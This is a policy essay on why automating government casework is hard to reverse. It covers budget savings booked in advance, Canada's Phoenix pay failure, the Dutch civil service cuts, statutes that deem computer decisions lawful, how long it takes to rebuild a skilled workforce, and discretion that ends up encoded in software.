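A minister who wants caseworkers to decide hard claims again needs money to pay them and permission to hire them. Before automation, she had both without asking because each year's budget started from the last one. Afterwards, she has to persuade colleagues who have other plans for the money to restore them. In some countries, she may also have to change the law.

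### How a forecast becomes a barrier

When the hypothetical benefits agency prepares to automate, the finance ministry includes the forecast saving of 700 million euros a year in its plans. This is a booked saving, meaning the ministry counts the money before it has been saved. The ministry then cuts the agency's allocation from 800 million euros to 100 million, and the cabinet uses the difference to fund hospitals and a tax cut.

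In year 4 the minister asks for 1,000 caseworkers to take over the claims that are hard to check. They would cost 80 million euros a year, a tenth of the agency's old budget but 80% of its present one. The finance minister treats the request as new spending and asks which hospital should get less money to pay for it. Caseworkers cost no more than they did before automation, but the people who want to hire them now have to make the case, rather than the people who want to abolish their jobs.

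A booked saving can do damage even earlier if the forecast was too optimistic. Suppose the system can handle only half the claims in its first year. The agency then needs 100 million euros for the system and 400 million for 5,000 caseworkers, but it has only 100 million. Its managers could ask for the missing 400 million and admit that the plan has failed, let 10,000 claims a day pile up, or let the system decide claims it isn't ready for. The last option costs nothing extra this year and may go unnoticed for some time.

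Governments sometimes cap an agency's staff numbers as well as its budget. Under a headcount ceiling, the agency can't employ 1,000 more caseworkers even if it finds the 80 million euros, unless the cabinet moves posts from elsewhere in government.

Severance pay also makes rehiring politically embarrassing. If every departing caseworker received a year's salary, the government spent 800 million euros, more than the system saves in its first year. The minister will have to explain why she paid people to leave and is now recruiting others for the same work. Selling the offices matters less, since the agency can rent space or let caseworkers work from home.

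### Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's government went through much of this sequence with Phoenix, the software that pays its employees. In 2009 it set out to replace a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the government expected to save about 70 million Canadian dollars a year from the 2016–17 financial year. Most of the saving would come from employing fewer pay advisers, who process pay and correct mistakes. The government eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser posts in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 550 posts, 460 of them for pay advisers, at a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

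The experienced staff left before the software arrived. The government moved the work to Miramichi between 2012 and early 2016, and Phoenix did not start until February 2016. Many advisers chose not to move, so the centre hired people who were new to the job. The saving depended on how many employees' pay files each adviser could handle:

| | Files per adviser | Files for 460 advisers |
|---|---|---|
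| Before centralisation | 184 | about 85,000 |
| Forecast after centralisation | 200 | 92,000 |
| Actual, July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 |
| Forecast with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |

If each adviser handled 150 files, the centre would have needed about 1,230 advisers for all 184,000 files, slightly more than the number of posts the government had eliminated. The executives in charge knew about the shortfall before Phoenix started. They did not revise the expected savings or hire more advisers, and they still assumed that productivity would more than double with the new software.

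The executives were just as reluctant to ask for more money. In 2012 IBM, which was building Phoenix, said it would cost 274 million dollars, but the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that approves such spending, had allowed 155 million. The executives responded by removing or postponing more than 100 functions, including the one that handled retroactive pay. They had also planned a trial in one department, but in June 2015 serious defects made it impossible to hold on time, and they cancelled it rather than delay the launch.

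Shortly before a meeting of more than 30 senior officials on 29 January 2016, 14 departments and agencies reported significant concerns about Phoenix. At the meeting, representatives of the department responsible for Phoenix said that these problems were solved or being dealt with. They also warned that waiting would be risky, partly because the department lacked the money and pay advisers to keep the old system running. The department had already planned for a year without the old system, which was still in use to pay people that winter.

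Two weeks later the consulting firm Gartner recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay, and running the old system in parallel as a backup. The executives did not consider the advice before launch. They finished their own contingency plan less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. The plan mostly covered a complete breakdown. In all but one of its scenarios, Phoenix would keep operating while somebody fixed the problem.

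Phoenix kept paying people, but often the wrong amount. The share of employees with an error in their pay rose from 30% in April 2016 to 51% a year later, and by June 2017 the centre and the departments had more than 494,500 pay requests outstanding. The auditors judged Phoenix less efficient and less cost-effective than the system it had replaced.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada blamed the executives and the lack of independent oversight, not the budget process. The executives never asked the Treasury Board for more money, so nobody knows whether it would have refused. Phoenix is therefore good evidence that a saving already counted in the budget can discourage managers from admitting that they need people, but weaker evidence that a government will refuse to pay for people when asked. Once the failure was public, the department opened satellite centres to process more pay.

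Canada is still dealing with the failure ten years later. On 30 September 2025 the pay centre had 233,653 overdue transactions, affecting 133,619 employees, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government's new pay system*. Two-thirds of these transactions were more than a year old. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) gives a more favourable comparison, with 65% fewer transactions waiting at the centre in March 2026 than at the peak in January 2018. But the department had also aimed to clear everything older than a year by March 2026, and its own reports indicated that it would miss that target.

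The government is replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, and all departments are due to move by March 2031, according to Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026). The preliminary cost estimate is more than 4.2 billion dollars, or 60 times the annual saving Phoenix was supposed to produce. The comparison is a little unfair because Dayforce will also handle personnel records, but the 4.2 billion leaves out important costs of moving the departments over. Auditor General Karen Hogan called the estimate "rough" and expects the real figure to be higher. Phoenix had already cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars by 2018, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada.

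In January 2026 the department cut about three years from the schedule, partly to avoid the expense of running two pay systems side by side. Gartner had recommended running systems in parallel in its 2016 advice. The department may have good reasons this time, since Dayforce is still in planning and there is time to adjust. But shortening the overlap is the easiest way to save money on a changeover, and the overlap is what would let the government go back to the old system.

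### The Dutch plan to cut 25,000 jobs

On 26 October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut spending on the central civil service by 900 million euros in 2027, with the cut rising to 3.5 billion a year from 2035. It estimates that this means about 25,000 fewer full-time posts (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet werkt aan slagvaardige overheid*, 2026). The cabinet will present its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027, and the details of the cuts will follow in the spring budget memorandum. The government therefore set the size of the 2027 cut before explaining how AI would help to achieve it.

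The press called the Dutch government's plan to cut 25,000 jobs AI-led, which goes further than the government's statement. The cabinet also wants to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year, buy more things jointly, standardise its IT and stop doing some tasks. The saving works out at 140,000 euros per post, so it presumably includes more than salaries. Police and defence are exempt, but some departments could shrink by 45% or even 60%, according to a letter to parliament described in The Straits Times' *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul* (2026). Some agencies may therefore have to rely heavily on software.

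Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor of public service, told EenVandaag's *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* that the cabinet should have begun by asking, ministry by ministry, why people joined in recent years and what they achieved. He also doubts that AI can replace officials who deal directly with citizens and businesses.

The previous cabinet booked savings in the same way. In March 2025 it planned a 22% cut that would grow to 1 billion euros a year (Rijksoverheid, 2025). *Vernieuwing van de Rijksdienst* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026), the interior ministry's letter to parliament, confirms that the savings were booked against departments' running-cost budgets from 2025 onwards. Staff numbers still rose by 2% in 2025. The ministry argues that the cut was already working, since staff numbers had grown by 6% the year before.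 It may be right, but one year of slower growth is weak evidence.

Two other parts of the new plan would make a return to staff harder. The government wants one workplace for every two employees and will dispose of surplus buildings. Eric van der Burg, the junior minister in charge, has said that offices are rarely 70% full on the busiest days and that the spare ones could become homes or hotels, according to Novosti's *Nezapamćen rez*. If so, losing the offices would matter little. The government also wants fewer advisory bodies and far fewer than the roughly 400 policy evaluations it now carries out each year. Losing evaluations could matter much more, because a ministry that doesn't know a service has got worse won't ask for money to repair it.

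Van der Burg seems aware of the danger of losing the wrong people. He does not plan a general hiring freeze, and he warned that government work could stall if key employees left without replacements.

Other governments have been more cautious about booking savings from AI. In October 2026 Britain's Treasury announced 16 billion pounds of efficiencies and savings, but it mentioned AI only in places and put no figure on the savings from it, according to The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026). France is giving all public employees an AI assistant but has said it won't accept AI that replaces them. In a ten-month trial the assistant cut the time spent on writing tasks by about 12% and on summarising documents by 16%. Those gains are useful, but an official who writes for a quarter of the day would save about 3% of her time. A finance ministry would have to add up the time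 saved by about 33 such officials to abolish one post.

### Why earlier cuts didn't last

Dutch history is the best argument against a strict fiscal ratchet. The central civil service stayed between 115,000 and 125,000 full-time posts from 2000 to 2018, as EenVandaag reports. It then grew to a record 160,000 by the end of 2025, a rise of 41% since 2018 according to The Straits Times. Previous cabinets had promised to cut it, but their ministries still found the money for more officials. The Straits Times also quotes Marieke Blom, chief economist at the bank ING, as saying that earlier staff cuts were followed by more hiring.

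The number of officials grew partly because politicians kept adding work. *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Van der Burg* (2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, attributes some of the growth to the energy transition, nitrogen pollution and "recovery operations", which compensate people after government failures. So the state has hired officials to deal with its earlier mistakes, and it could presumably do so again after a failed automation project.

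The economist Maarten Allers told Müller, in *Vijf vragen over bezuiniging ambtenarij*, that when governments try to get rid of outside staff, they eventually hire more of them, because the cut leaves a gap in knowledge and experience. But Dutch ministries have a norm that outside staff should not exceed 10%, and they were still above it in 2025, at 13.1% (Rijksoverheid, 2026). A ministry that had to cut permanent posts and stay within that norm would have few legitimate ways to bring caseworkers back quickly.

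The staffing totals don't record whether a ministry that cut 500 claims assessors later hired 500 new ones or hired nitrogen experts instead. Growth in the total shows that cabinets can find money for staff, but not that they bring back the particular skills they lost.

It is also doubtful that this pattern would continue once software does the work. When a ministry dismisses officials and nobody takes over their cases, a queue forms. Applicants complain, newspapers print the waiting times, and the minister can point to the queue when she asks for more staff. With software, there is no queue. The invented agency wrongly refuses 300 people a day, but it answers everyone on the day they apply, so the minister has no waiting list to show the finance ministry. The pressure that brought officials back in the past would be weakest where the system makes wrong decisions without delay.

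AI can also create work. Blom pointed out that people may use it to bombard government with complaints. A study by Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and others, described in the same article, found 84 cases in 11 countries of surges in complaints, court claims and other requests that AI had made easier to write. An agency facing such a surge might hire more people, but if it already has an AI system that can answer letters, buying more capacity will probably be cheaper and will need no new posts. That may be the right choice for routine complaints.

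Governments will probably still rehire when a failure is visible and expensive, as Canada did when its own employees went unpaid. They have much less reason to rehire when a failure saves money and harms people who don't know they were wronged.

### Laws that let a computer decide

A statute usually gives the power to decide a claim to a minister or a senior official, who may delegate it to other officials. It is less clear whether software can exercise that power. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter offering to settle his tax debt for a lump sum, which he paid. The tax office later demanded interest. Most of the judges on the Full Federal Court held that the letter contained no binding decision to waive the interest, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one.

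Australia's parliament had already dealt with this problem in social security. Under section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and the law treats each one as the department head's own. Lawyers call this a deeming provision. Section 495A of the Migration Act 1958 gives the immigration minister a similar power. In Britain, the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make decisions, provided that an official is responsible for operating it.

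None of these laws obliges an agency to use computers. The department head in Australia could end the arrangement and return decisions to officials without asking parliament. But the deeming provision removes a reason to keep staff. Without it, an agency needs officials to make its decisions valid, and those officials could take over if the software failed. The provision allows the agency to keep issuing refusals after its last caseworker has left.

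Such a provision also becomes difficult to repeal. If parliament repealed it in year 8 of the invented example, the automated system could no longer lawfully decide 20,000 claims a day, and the agency would have nobody else to decide them. Parliament would have to delay the repeal until the agency had obtained money from the finance ministry and then hired and trained people.

A decision can be unlawful even when a deeming provision covers it. Australia already had such a provision when it ran Robodebt, but the scheme was unlawful because averaging contradicted the rules on income, no matter who applied it.

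Australia has been reconsidering these laws because of Robodebt. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, under which the people affected would have a clear path to review and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a framework in late 2024. From 10 December 2026, a separate amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer. Disclosure may help claimants realise that they should complain. A right to review by a person would do more to make automation reversible, because the agency would have to employ people who can decide claims.

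German law keeps people involved more directly. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if another law permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgment. Tax offices may assess returns automatically, but a taxpayer who adds an explanation in a special field of the form gives the office a reason to have an official review the return. Tax offices therefore still need officials who can assess returns. A parliament can weaken this protection without repealing it by rewriting benefit rules to leave nothing to judgment. It might do so for good reasons, since simpler rules are also easier for applicants and caseworkers to follow.

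### Deadlines that people can't meet

Once a system decides claims in a day, politicians may be tempted to guarantee every applicant an answer within a week by law. Some laws already attach consequences to slow decisions. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, a business that applies for a permit generally gets it by default if it hears nothing within the set period, unless the country has good public-interest reasons for a different rule.

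Suppose parliament requires the invented agency to decide every claim within five working days and treats any undecided claim as granted. If the minister switches the AI system off and has only 1,000 caseworkers, 18,000 claims a day will go undecided and be granted automatically after a week, whether or not the applicants qualify. The finance ministry would not allow that. If the law instead treated undecided claims as refused, switching the system off would replace 300 wrong refusals a day with thousands.

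Some claims would be hard to check within a five-day limit however many caseworkers the agency hired, because a foreign employer may take months to answer a letter. The deadline would even provide a legal excuse for the drifted system's refusals, since refusing a claim on the first day for lack of evidence would be one of the few ways to decide it on time. Parliament would have to change the deadline before anyone could decide these claims properly.

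This danger is still mostly hypothetical. National authorities set the permit deadlines for human officials, before AI administration existed. The United Arab Emirates' aim of halving the time government operations take is a cabinet target, which the cabinet can drop more easily than parliament can amend a statute. But the Dutch government is preparing something similar for data. It wants residents and businesses not to have to supply information the state already holds, and it has given itself two years to work out a legal solution for sharing data between government bodies. Most people would welcome this, but if the law were carelessly drafted, a caseworker who distrusted an official record might have no right to ask the applicant for a better one.

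### Following the Dutch posts

The Netherlands could provide much better evidence than exists now, because it plans large cuts and already publishes staff numbers every year and vacancies every six months. Beyond these totals, researchers would need to track posts by task, such as checking tax returns or assessing disability, and record whether software took over the task, whether the ministry achieved the saving booked in its budget, and whether it later asked for staff. They would also need to know how the finance ministry responded to those requests, including any it turned down informally before they reached a budget document.

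A post that is never restored doesn't by itself show that cuts are hard to reverse, because the software may be doing the work well. So for each task, experienced reviewers would also have to decide a sample of cases again from the original evidence. If ministries whose systems had clearly got worse won back staff about as often as ministries with long queues, the fiscal ratchet would be weak, and booked savings would be an ordinary obstacle that a determined minister could overcome. If staff came back only where there was a queue, there would be a strong case that the cuts are hard to reverse.

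The reviewers would have to start before the experienced officials leave, and their pay would have to come from the budgets the cabinet is cutting.

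## How long it takes to rebuild a skilled workforce

Even if the minister gets the money and permission to hire, she still needs people who can decide claims that involve foreign records, and no university teaches that. Caseworkers learn it at the agency, mostly from other caseworkers, so how fast the agency can train new ones depends on how many of the old ones are left.

### What an experienced official takes with her

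A caseworker who retires after 25 years of deciding claims from people who worked abroad may leave her handbook on the agency's server, but her successor won't know which chapters are out of date. The US tax authority, the IRS, had a similar problem in 2025, when the Treasury and the Department of Government Efficiency repeatedly asked its officials to justify individual contracts. The officials struggled with some of the questions because the procurement staff who best knew the technical details had left, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

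Much of what the caseworker knew wasn't in the handbook. She could often tell whether a gap in a foreign employment record meant the applicant had stopped working or the employer had changed its name. She couldn't have written a rule for this, because the signs differ from case to case. She also knew who to call at a foreign pension authority, and he answered because he knew her, whereas a new caseworker has to write to the general address and wait for a reply.

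An experienced caseworker can also explain to recruits why they got a claim wrong, and a few years later those recruits can teach others. An agency that loses her also loses the caseworkers she would have trained, and the ones they would have trained in turn.

### Air traffic controllers after 1981

In August 1981 more than 11,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike, and the government fired them. The number of fully qualified controllers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) fell from 13,200 just before the strike to about 3,400 afterwards, according to McLure's 1986 testimony to Congress for GAO, *Conditions Within the Air Traffic Control Work Force at Six FAA Facilities*. By September 1985 the number had risen to 8,300. Five years later it was 10,800, still about 2,400 fewer than before the strike, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1991).

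The total number of controllers recovered much sooner than the number of qualified ones. The FAA reached its goal of about 12,500 controllers in 1985, but a third of them were trainees. Ten years after the strike, the FAA was only 4% below its overall staffing goal, but GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991) found that some of the country's busiest facilities were still well short of the staff they needed.

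Before the strike, a controller took four to five years to qualify. The government then roughly halved the training time by waiving the minimum period that trainees had to spend in each grade. But about half the trainees failed or gave up. Only 58% of recruits passed the FAA's academy. At the New York Center, which had lost 243 qualified controllers, managers estimated that 59% of academy graduates dropped out during on-site training. At those rates, about 24 of every 100 recruits meant for New York would qualify. After four years, the centre had replaced 57 of the 243 controllers it lost.

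The remaining controllers had to handle traffic and teach at the same time. Controllers at the New York Center worked more than 60,000 hours of overtime in the 1984 financial year. Supervisors in the area spent almost 40% of their time directing aircraft, and most thought this hindered their supervision. GAO's *FAA Air Traffic Controller Staffing and Related Issues* reported that in 1987 some facilities still couldn't provide enough cover and qualified instructors, even with more overtime.

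Thousands of trained controllers were available, but a presidential directive barred the FAA from rehiring the strikers, as GAO noted in 1997. When GAO surveyed the workforce in the 1980s, most controllers still working opposed taking any of the strikers back. A benefits agency that had laid off its caseworkers would have no similar dispute to stop it from rehiring them.

The FAA's slow recovery makes rebuilding a workforce look somewhat harder than it is, because the agency thought it had employed too many controllers before the strike and didn't want to replace them all. But it wanted 75% of its controllers to be fully qualified, and most facilities were below that level in 1990.

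### Two research agencies that moved

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved most posts at two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. It gave the staff about four months to decide whether to go, and many left the agencies. The Economic Research Service, which mostly employs economists, shrank from 273 permanent full-time staff in September 2018 to about 150 in July 2020. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants, fell from 288 to about 150. By June 2022 the Economic Research Service had 285 and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture had 323, according to GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022).

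Their output also fell and recovered. The research service published half as many journal articles and research reports in the 2020 financial year as in 2018, according to Government Executive (2023), but its output rose again in 2021. Throughout, it kept publishing the market outlook reports that the law requires, because its managers gave them priority. The institute's median time to process a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235, but in the next round it processed applications faster than in any of the previous five years.

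It is fair to call this a recovery in two to three years, but the agencies took longer to regain experienced staff. Before the move, more than 80% of employees at each agency had worked there for over two years. In September 2021, 66% of staff at the research service and 79% at the institute had worked there for two years or less. Counts of reports and processing days don't measure whether the newcomers' judgment was as good as their predecessors'.

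The research agencies kept about half their staff and could recruit people who already had most of the skills. Universities train economists, for example, and the research service had slightly more of them in 2021 than in 2018. The hypothetical automated benefits agency might have neither advantage. It would be more like Canada's Phoenix pay centre, which had to hire people who were new to the job. Even the research agencies were slow to start hiring, because too few managers remained to make the decisions.

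### The federal workforce since 2025

The US government has since lost staff on a much larger scale. In 2025, 348,219 people left and 116,912 joined, according to Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026). FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce cuts* puts the net loss since January 2025 at nearly 265,000. *Workforce Changes*, from the government's human resources department, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), gives a later count of 258,108 as of September 2026, with some defence data missing.

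These losses are a test of how readily a government restores posts after a sudden cut, though AI did not obviously cause them. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he had yet to see technology entirely displace an employee.

Agencies have refilled some of these jobs. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, studied employees who had accepted the government's offer of paid leave followed by resignation. By June 2026 it could match 20,557 of them with a new hire in the same occupation and the same part of an agency, often at a more junior level, MeriTalk reported. OPM replied that agencies had not replaced about 85% of the people who took the offer (Newhouse, 2026, *Agencies backfilled 20,600 employees who left government under the deferred resignation programs*). About 141,000 people took it, so the two figures are consistent.

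The IRS lost 31,273 employees between January 2025 and January 2026 and hired about 2,000, a net cut of 28%, according to the *Snapshot Report* by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration. The Washington Times (2026) reported that roughly 8,600 of those who left had worked there for at least 21 years, and that the 2,000 hires included 422 people the agency had bought out and then decided it needed. Former staff like these can presumably start work at once, which makes them the fastest source of skill as long as they remember the job and are willing to return.

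The IRS showed that an agency with money can grow quickly. Its examination and collection staff rose from 20,098 to 27,217 in the year to September 2024, then fell to 17,517 by January 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. But during that growth, about 20,000 existing employees could help train the 7,000 added, and the figures don't show how soon the new employees could handle a difficult audit.

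Hiring has recovered very unevenly. Haddad (2026), in *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, analysed OPM's data for January to August 2026. Across government, permanent hiring was about a quarter below normal and rising. But the IRS hired only one revenue agent (an official who audits taxpayers), compared with about 370 in a usual year. It also hired 822 tax examiners, but 821 were temporary or on fixed terms.

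The invented agency's caseworkers most closely resemble a group of claims examiners at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who decide veterans' disability claims. About 2,600 have left since January 2025, and the department has hired 19. It usually hires about 1,000 in the first eight months of a year. The department may not want more examiners, so this doesn't prove that it couldn't find or train them. But while it hires so few, the remaining examiners have almost nobody to pass their skills on to.

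Staff cuts can also damage the AI systems meant to make up for them. GAO reported that the IRS's research and analytics unit had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time. A separate technology team lost half its staff and suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The IRS had not worked out which AI skills it needed or how to get them, and a hiring freeze kept it from recruiting data scientists. It agreed with all of GAO's recommendations, which included making a plan to identify and acquire those skills.

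IRS officials told GAO that fewer auditors would also mean fewer audits, and so less data to train new AI models or retrain old ones after a change in tax law. The problem would be worse at the invented agency. After its AI system had decided every claim for eight years, neither a new AI system nor a new caseworker would have any recent human decisions to learn from.

### A training model for the invented agency

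A simple model gives a rough idea of how long the invented agency would need. Suppose that training takes 18 months. In each 18-month cycle every experienced official trains four recruits, 70% of whom stay, and 85% of the existing officials stay too. Each official at the start of a cycle therefore becomes

0.85 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.65

officials at the end of it. If the agency starts with N officials, the number of years it needs to reach 10,000 is

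1.5 × ln(10,000 / N) / ln(3.65)

The number of officials grows by a factor of 3.65 each cycle. With 200 left, the agency has 730 after one cycle, about 2,700 after two and 9,700 after three, so it reaches 10,000 after about 4.5 years. With 20 left, reaching 10,000 takes 7.2 years, and with none left, the agency can't start rebuilding.

The results change as follows when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

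| Assumption | Years from 200 officials | Years from 20 officials |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| 70% of existing officials stay, not 85% | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| 50% of recruits stay, not 70% | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Each official trains two recruits, not four | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| New officials work for one cycle before they teach | 7.4 | 12.3 |
| Training takes three years, not 18 months | 9.1 | 14.4 |

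Losing more of the existing officials in each cycle makes little difference to the rebuilding time, because recruits soon outnumber them. The length of training and the number of recruits per teacher matter much more. So does the assumption that someone who has just finished training can immediately teach four others, though this is probably too optimistic for the hard claims. A recruit can learn the rules in 18 months, but she may not yet have seen how many of her decisions are upheld on appeal.

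Starting with 200 officials instead of 20 also shortens the rebuilding by 2.7 years, and paying the additional 180 would cost about 14 million euros a year. An agency with 20 officials would need 3.4 years instead of 7.2 if it persuaded 500 of its former caseworkers to come back and teach.

The FAA's experience suggests that the original assumptions are optimistic. Its qualified workforce grew from 3,400 to 8,300 in about 50 months, or roughly 1.4-fold every 18 months rather than the assumed 3.65-fold. At the FAA's pace, an agency with 200 officials would need about 18 years to reach 10,000. That estimate is too pessimistic for a benefits agency, because controllers had to keep aircraft apart while they taught, and the FAA had reason to fail any trainee it had doubts about. But the hypothetical agency's officials may also have other duties, and 200 people teaching 800 recruits would have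 little time left to decide claims or audit the AI system.

The model also leaves out the supply of recruits. In the third cycle, the agency would have to find more than 10,000 people at once who want to assess disability claims, and to persuade them that the ministry won't automate their jobs again in a few years.

Rebuilding a smaller workforce would be much quicker. Under the original assumptions, an agency that wanted only the 1,000 officials needed for the hard claims would reach that number in 1.9 years if it started with 200 officials and in 4.5 years if it started with 20.

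### When nobody has ever done the job

New professions do begin, although the model, taken literally, implies that they can't. When parliament creates a new benefit, nobody has ever decided a claim for it. The first officials, who usually come from related programmes, make their best guess at what the statute requires, and appeals gradually correct their mistakes.

An agency with no caseworkers could recruit new ones, but they would have to work out how to do the job with no one experienced to teach them. They would learn of their mistakes only when applicants appealed and tribunals ruled, which can take years. In the meantime, they might decide more claims wrongly than the automated system they replaced.

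Rebuilding a workforce is harder if related programmes have automated too. A benefits agency that has lost its caseworkers could recruit from the tax office, the pension service or a private insurer, as long as those still employ people who assess claims. If they all automate, each may have done so expecting to hire from the others. An agency that dismisses its last caseworker can therefore make it harder for the others to reverse their automation, without noticing any disadvantage to itself.

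The hardest case is a programme that an AI system has run from the beginning. Suppose a government introduces a benefit that adjusts every household's payment each week, using dozens of data sources and rules too detailed to apply by hand. If the government later wants people to decide these claims, it will have no retired officials to call back, no old handbook and no past human decisions to compare new ones with. It would probably have to design a simpler benefit before officials could take over.

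Even then, some people outside the agency would know part of the work. Charity workers who advise applicants, lawyers who handle appeals, and tribunal members all know which evidence persuades a tribunal. Twenty of them might be enough to start training new staff, although they have mostly seen claims that went wrong and would have to learn what an ordinary claim looks like.

### Could AI tutors and simpler rules speed this up?

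AI tutors might make rebuilding faster than past training times suggest. In the model, halving the training time from 18 months to nine would roughly halve the wait, to 2.3 years if the agency starts with 200 officials and 3.6 years if it starts with 20. If training still took 18 months but a tutor allowed each official to train eight recruits in that time, the agency would need 3.1 years starting with 200 officials and 5 years starting with 20.

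The controllers' history supports part of this. A waiver roughly halved the time they needed to qualify, so some of the old training period must have been due to personnel rules rather than the difficulty of the job. McLure noted that the FAA also created 1,500 posts for assistants who did mainly clerical work and never directed aircraft. An agency could similarly use AI to gather documents and draft letters while recruits concentrate on judging evidence. But the FAA still had a high dropout rate even with shorter training.

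The learning experiments described earlier give reason for caution about training people with AI, since novice software engineers who had an AI assistant understood the code less well. But they don't rule out good AI tutors, which would make learners try first and then explain their mistakes instead of finishing the work for them. The IRS can't hire, so it is relying on training its existing staff in AI skills, which GAO expects to close some but not all of the gaps.

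Simpler rules would help with claims that are hard because the rulebook is long. They would do less for a woman whose former employer abroad has closed, because her problem is missing records. Parliament could simplify cases like hers too, for instance by allowing an applicant's own statement when no record exists, but it would then have to tolerate more fraud.

An expert would have to check what an AI tutor teaches, as with a handbook written by AI. But with a good tutor, a few experts might be enough to train thousands of recruits. The pessimists' strongest argument would fail only if a tutor could train competent caseworkers without any experts, because the agency could then rebuild its workforce even after losing them all.

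### Measuring how people learn the work

An agency that still has caseworkers could test this by randomly assigning recruits to three groups. In the first, each experienced official would teach four recruits. In the second, an AI tutor would do most of the teaching and each official would supervise twenty recruits. The third group would have only the AI tutor. After 18 months, all the recruits would decide the same hard claims from the original records, without AI help. Experienced caseworkers would mark the decisions without knowing who had made them.

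If the third group did as well as the first, the number of officials an agency keeps would hardly affect how fast it could rebuild. If the second group did well and the third badly, the agency would need to keep a core of officials, but a small one would be enough. The agency should also count the recruits who drop out, because a method that produces excellent caseworkers but loses half its recruits may be slower than one that produces adequate caseworkers and keeps most of its recruits.

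Agencies don't reliably collect this kind of information. A recent GAO report found that the FAA, which has hired and trained air traffic controllers for decades, has no performance goals for that work and doesn't consistently use its data to assess the results. Outsiders may also find it harder to follow federal staffing. OPM closed two workforce dashboards to the public while it reviewed the underlying data, Heckman reported on 1 December 2026 in *OPM pulls federal workforce data from website to assess ‘extent’ of information*.

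The Department of Veterans Affairs could still provide a useful test if it starts hiring claims examiners again. Researchers could record how many recruits each remaining examiner trains, how many recruits stay, and how long they take to become as accurate as their trainers. The number of recruits per trainer would be the most valuable, because the figure of four used for the hypothetical agency is a guess, and halving it adds 2.7 years to the agency's wait even if it starts with 200 officials.

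## Rules that exist only in software

New caseworkers can't learn how an automated agency has been deciding claims just by reading the statute. Every benefit law leaves gaps, and the people who built the software filled them years ago. If they left no notes, the program may be the only record of the rules the agency follows.

### From a clause to a program

Suppose a law grants sickness benefit to anyone who has "worked for at least 26 weeks in the past year". To program this rule, an analyst at the software supplier has to decide what counts as a week of work. She could count every calendar week in which the applicant did any paid work, or add up the days worked and divide by five. The clause allows either reading. A cleaner who worked two days a week for 40 weeks would have 40 weeks of work under the first reading but only 16 under the second, so whether she gets the benefit depends on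 which one the analyst chooses.

The analyst, not Parliament, chose between these readings, and the minister probably never heard of them. A court could overturn the analyst's choice, but until somebody appeals, it is in effect the law. The cleaner may not appeal, because her refusal letter gives the reason as "fewer than 26 weeks of work" without explaining how the program counted the weeks.

The analyst's reading of the clause applies to all 5 million claims. Caseworkers would also have had to interpret it, but each caseworker at the hypothetical benefits agency decided only 500 claims a year, and a colleague might have read the clause differently.

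*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift at the Dutch agency that awards student grants. Its officials once knew many of the students, telephoned them to ask how they were doing, and had wide discretion. A student who arrived at the office by car might get nothing, and a girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes.

The agency brought in computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. It needed standard categories of decision to print standard letters, and it needed the same information from every student to sort them into those categories. By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail, and form processors replaced the officials. The few people the agency kept who could judge a case worked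 in the department that handled objections.

Bovens and Zouridis call the last stage of this process a system-level bureaucracy. System designers, and the lawyers who work with them, now have much of the discretion that caseworkers used to have. This has advantages. A computer isn't influenced by seeing who came by car, and Bovens and Zouridis cite research that found better legal quality in decisions fully supported by expert systems. But designers still have to decide what vague terms mean. The designers of the student grants system programmed a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court rejected.

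Lawmakers may also change the law to suit the software. Until 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. The government then introduced fixed fines and a central computer system to collect them, and prosecutors lost that power. If the Netherlands had put people back in charge of speeding fines, those people would have had to apply a law written for the computer system.

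### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

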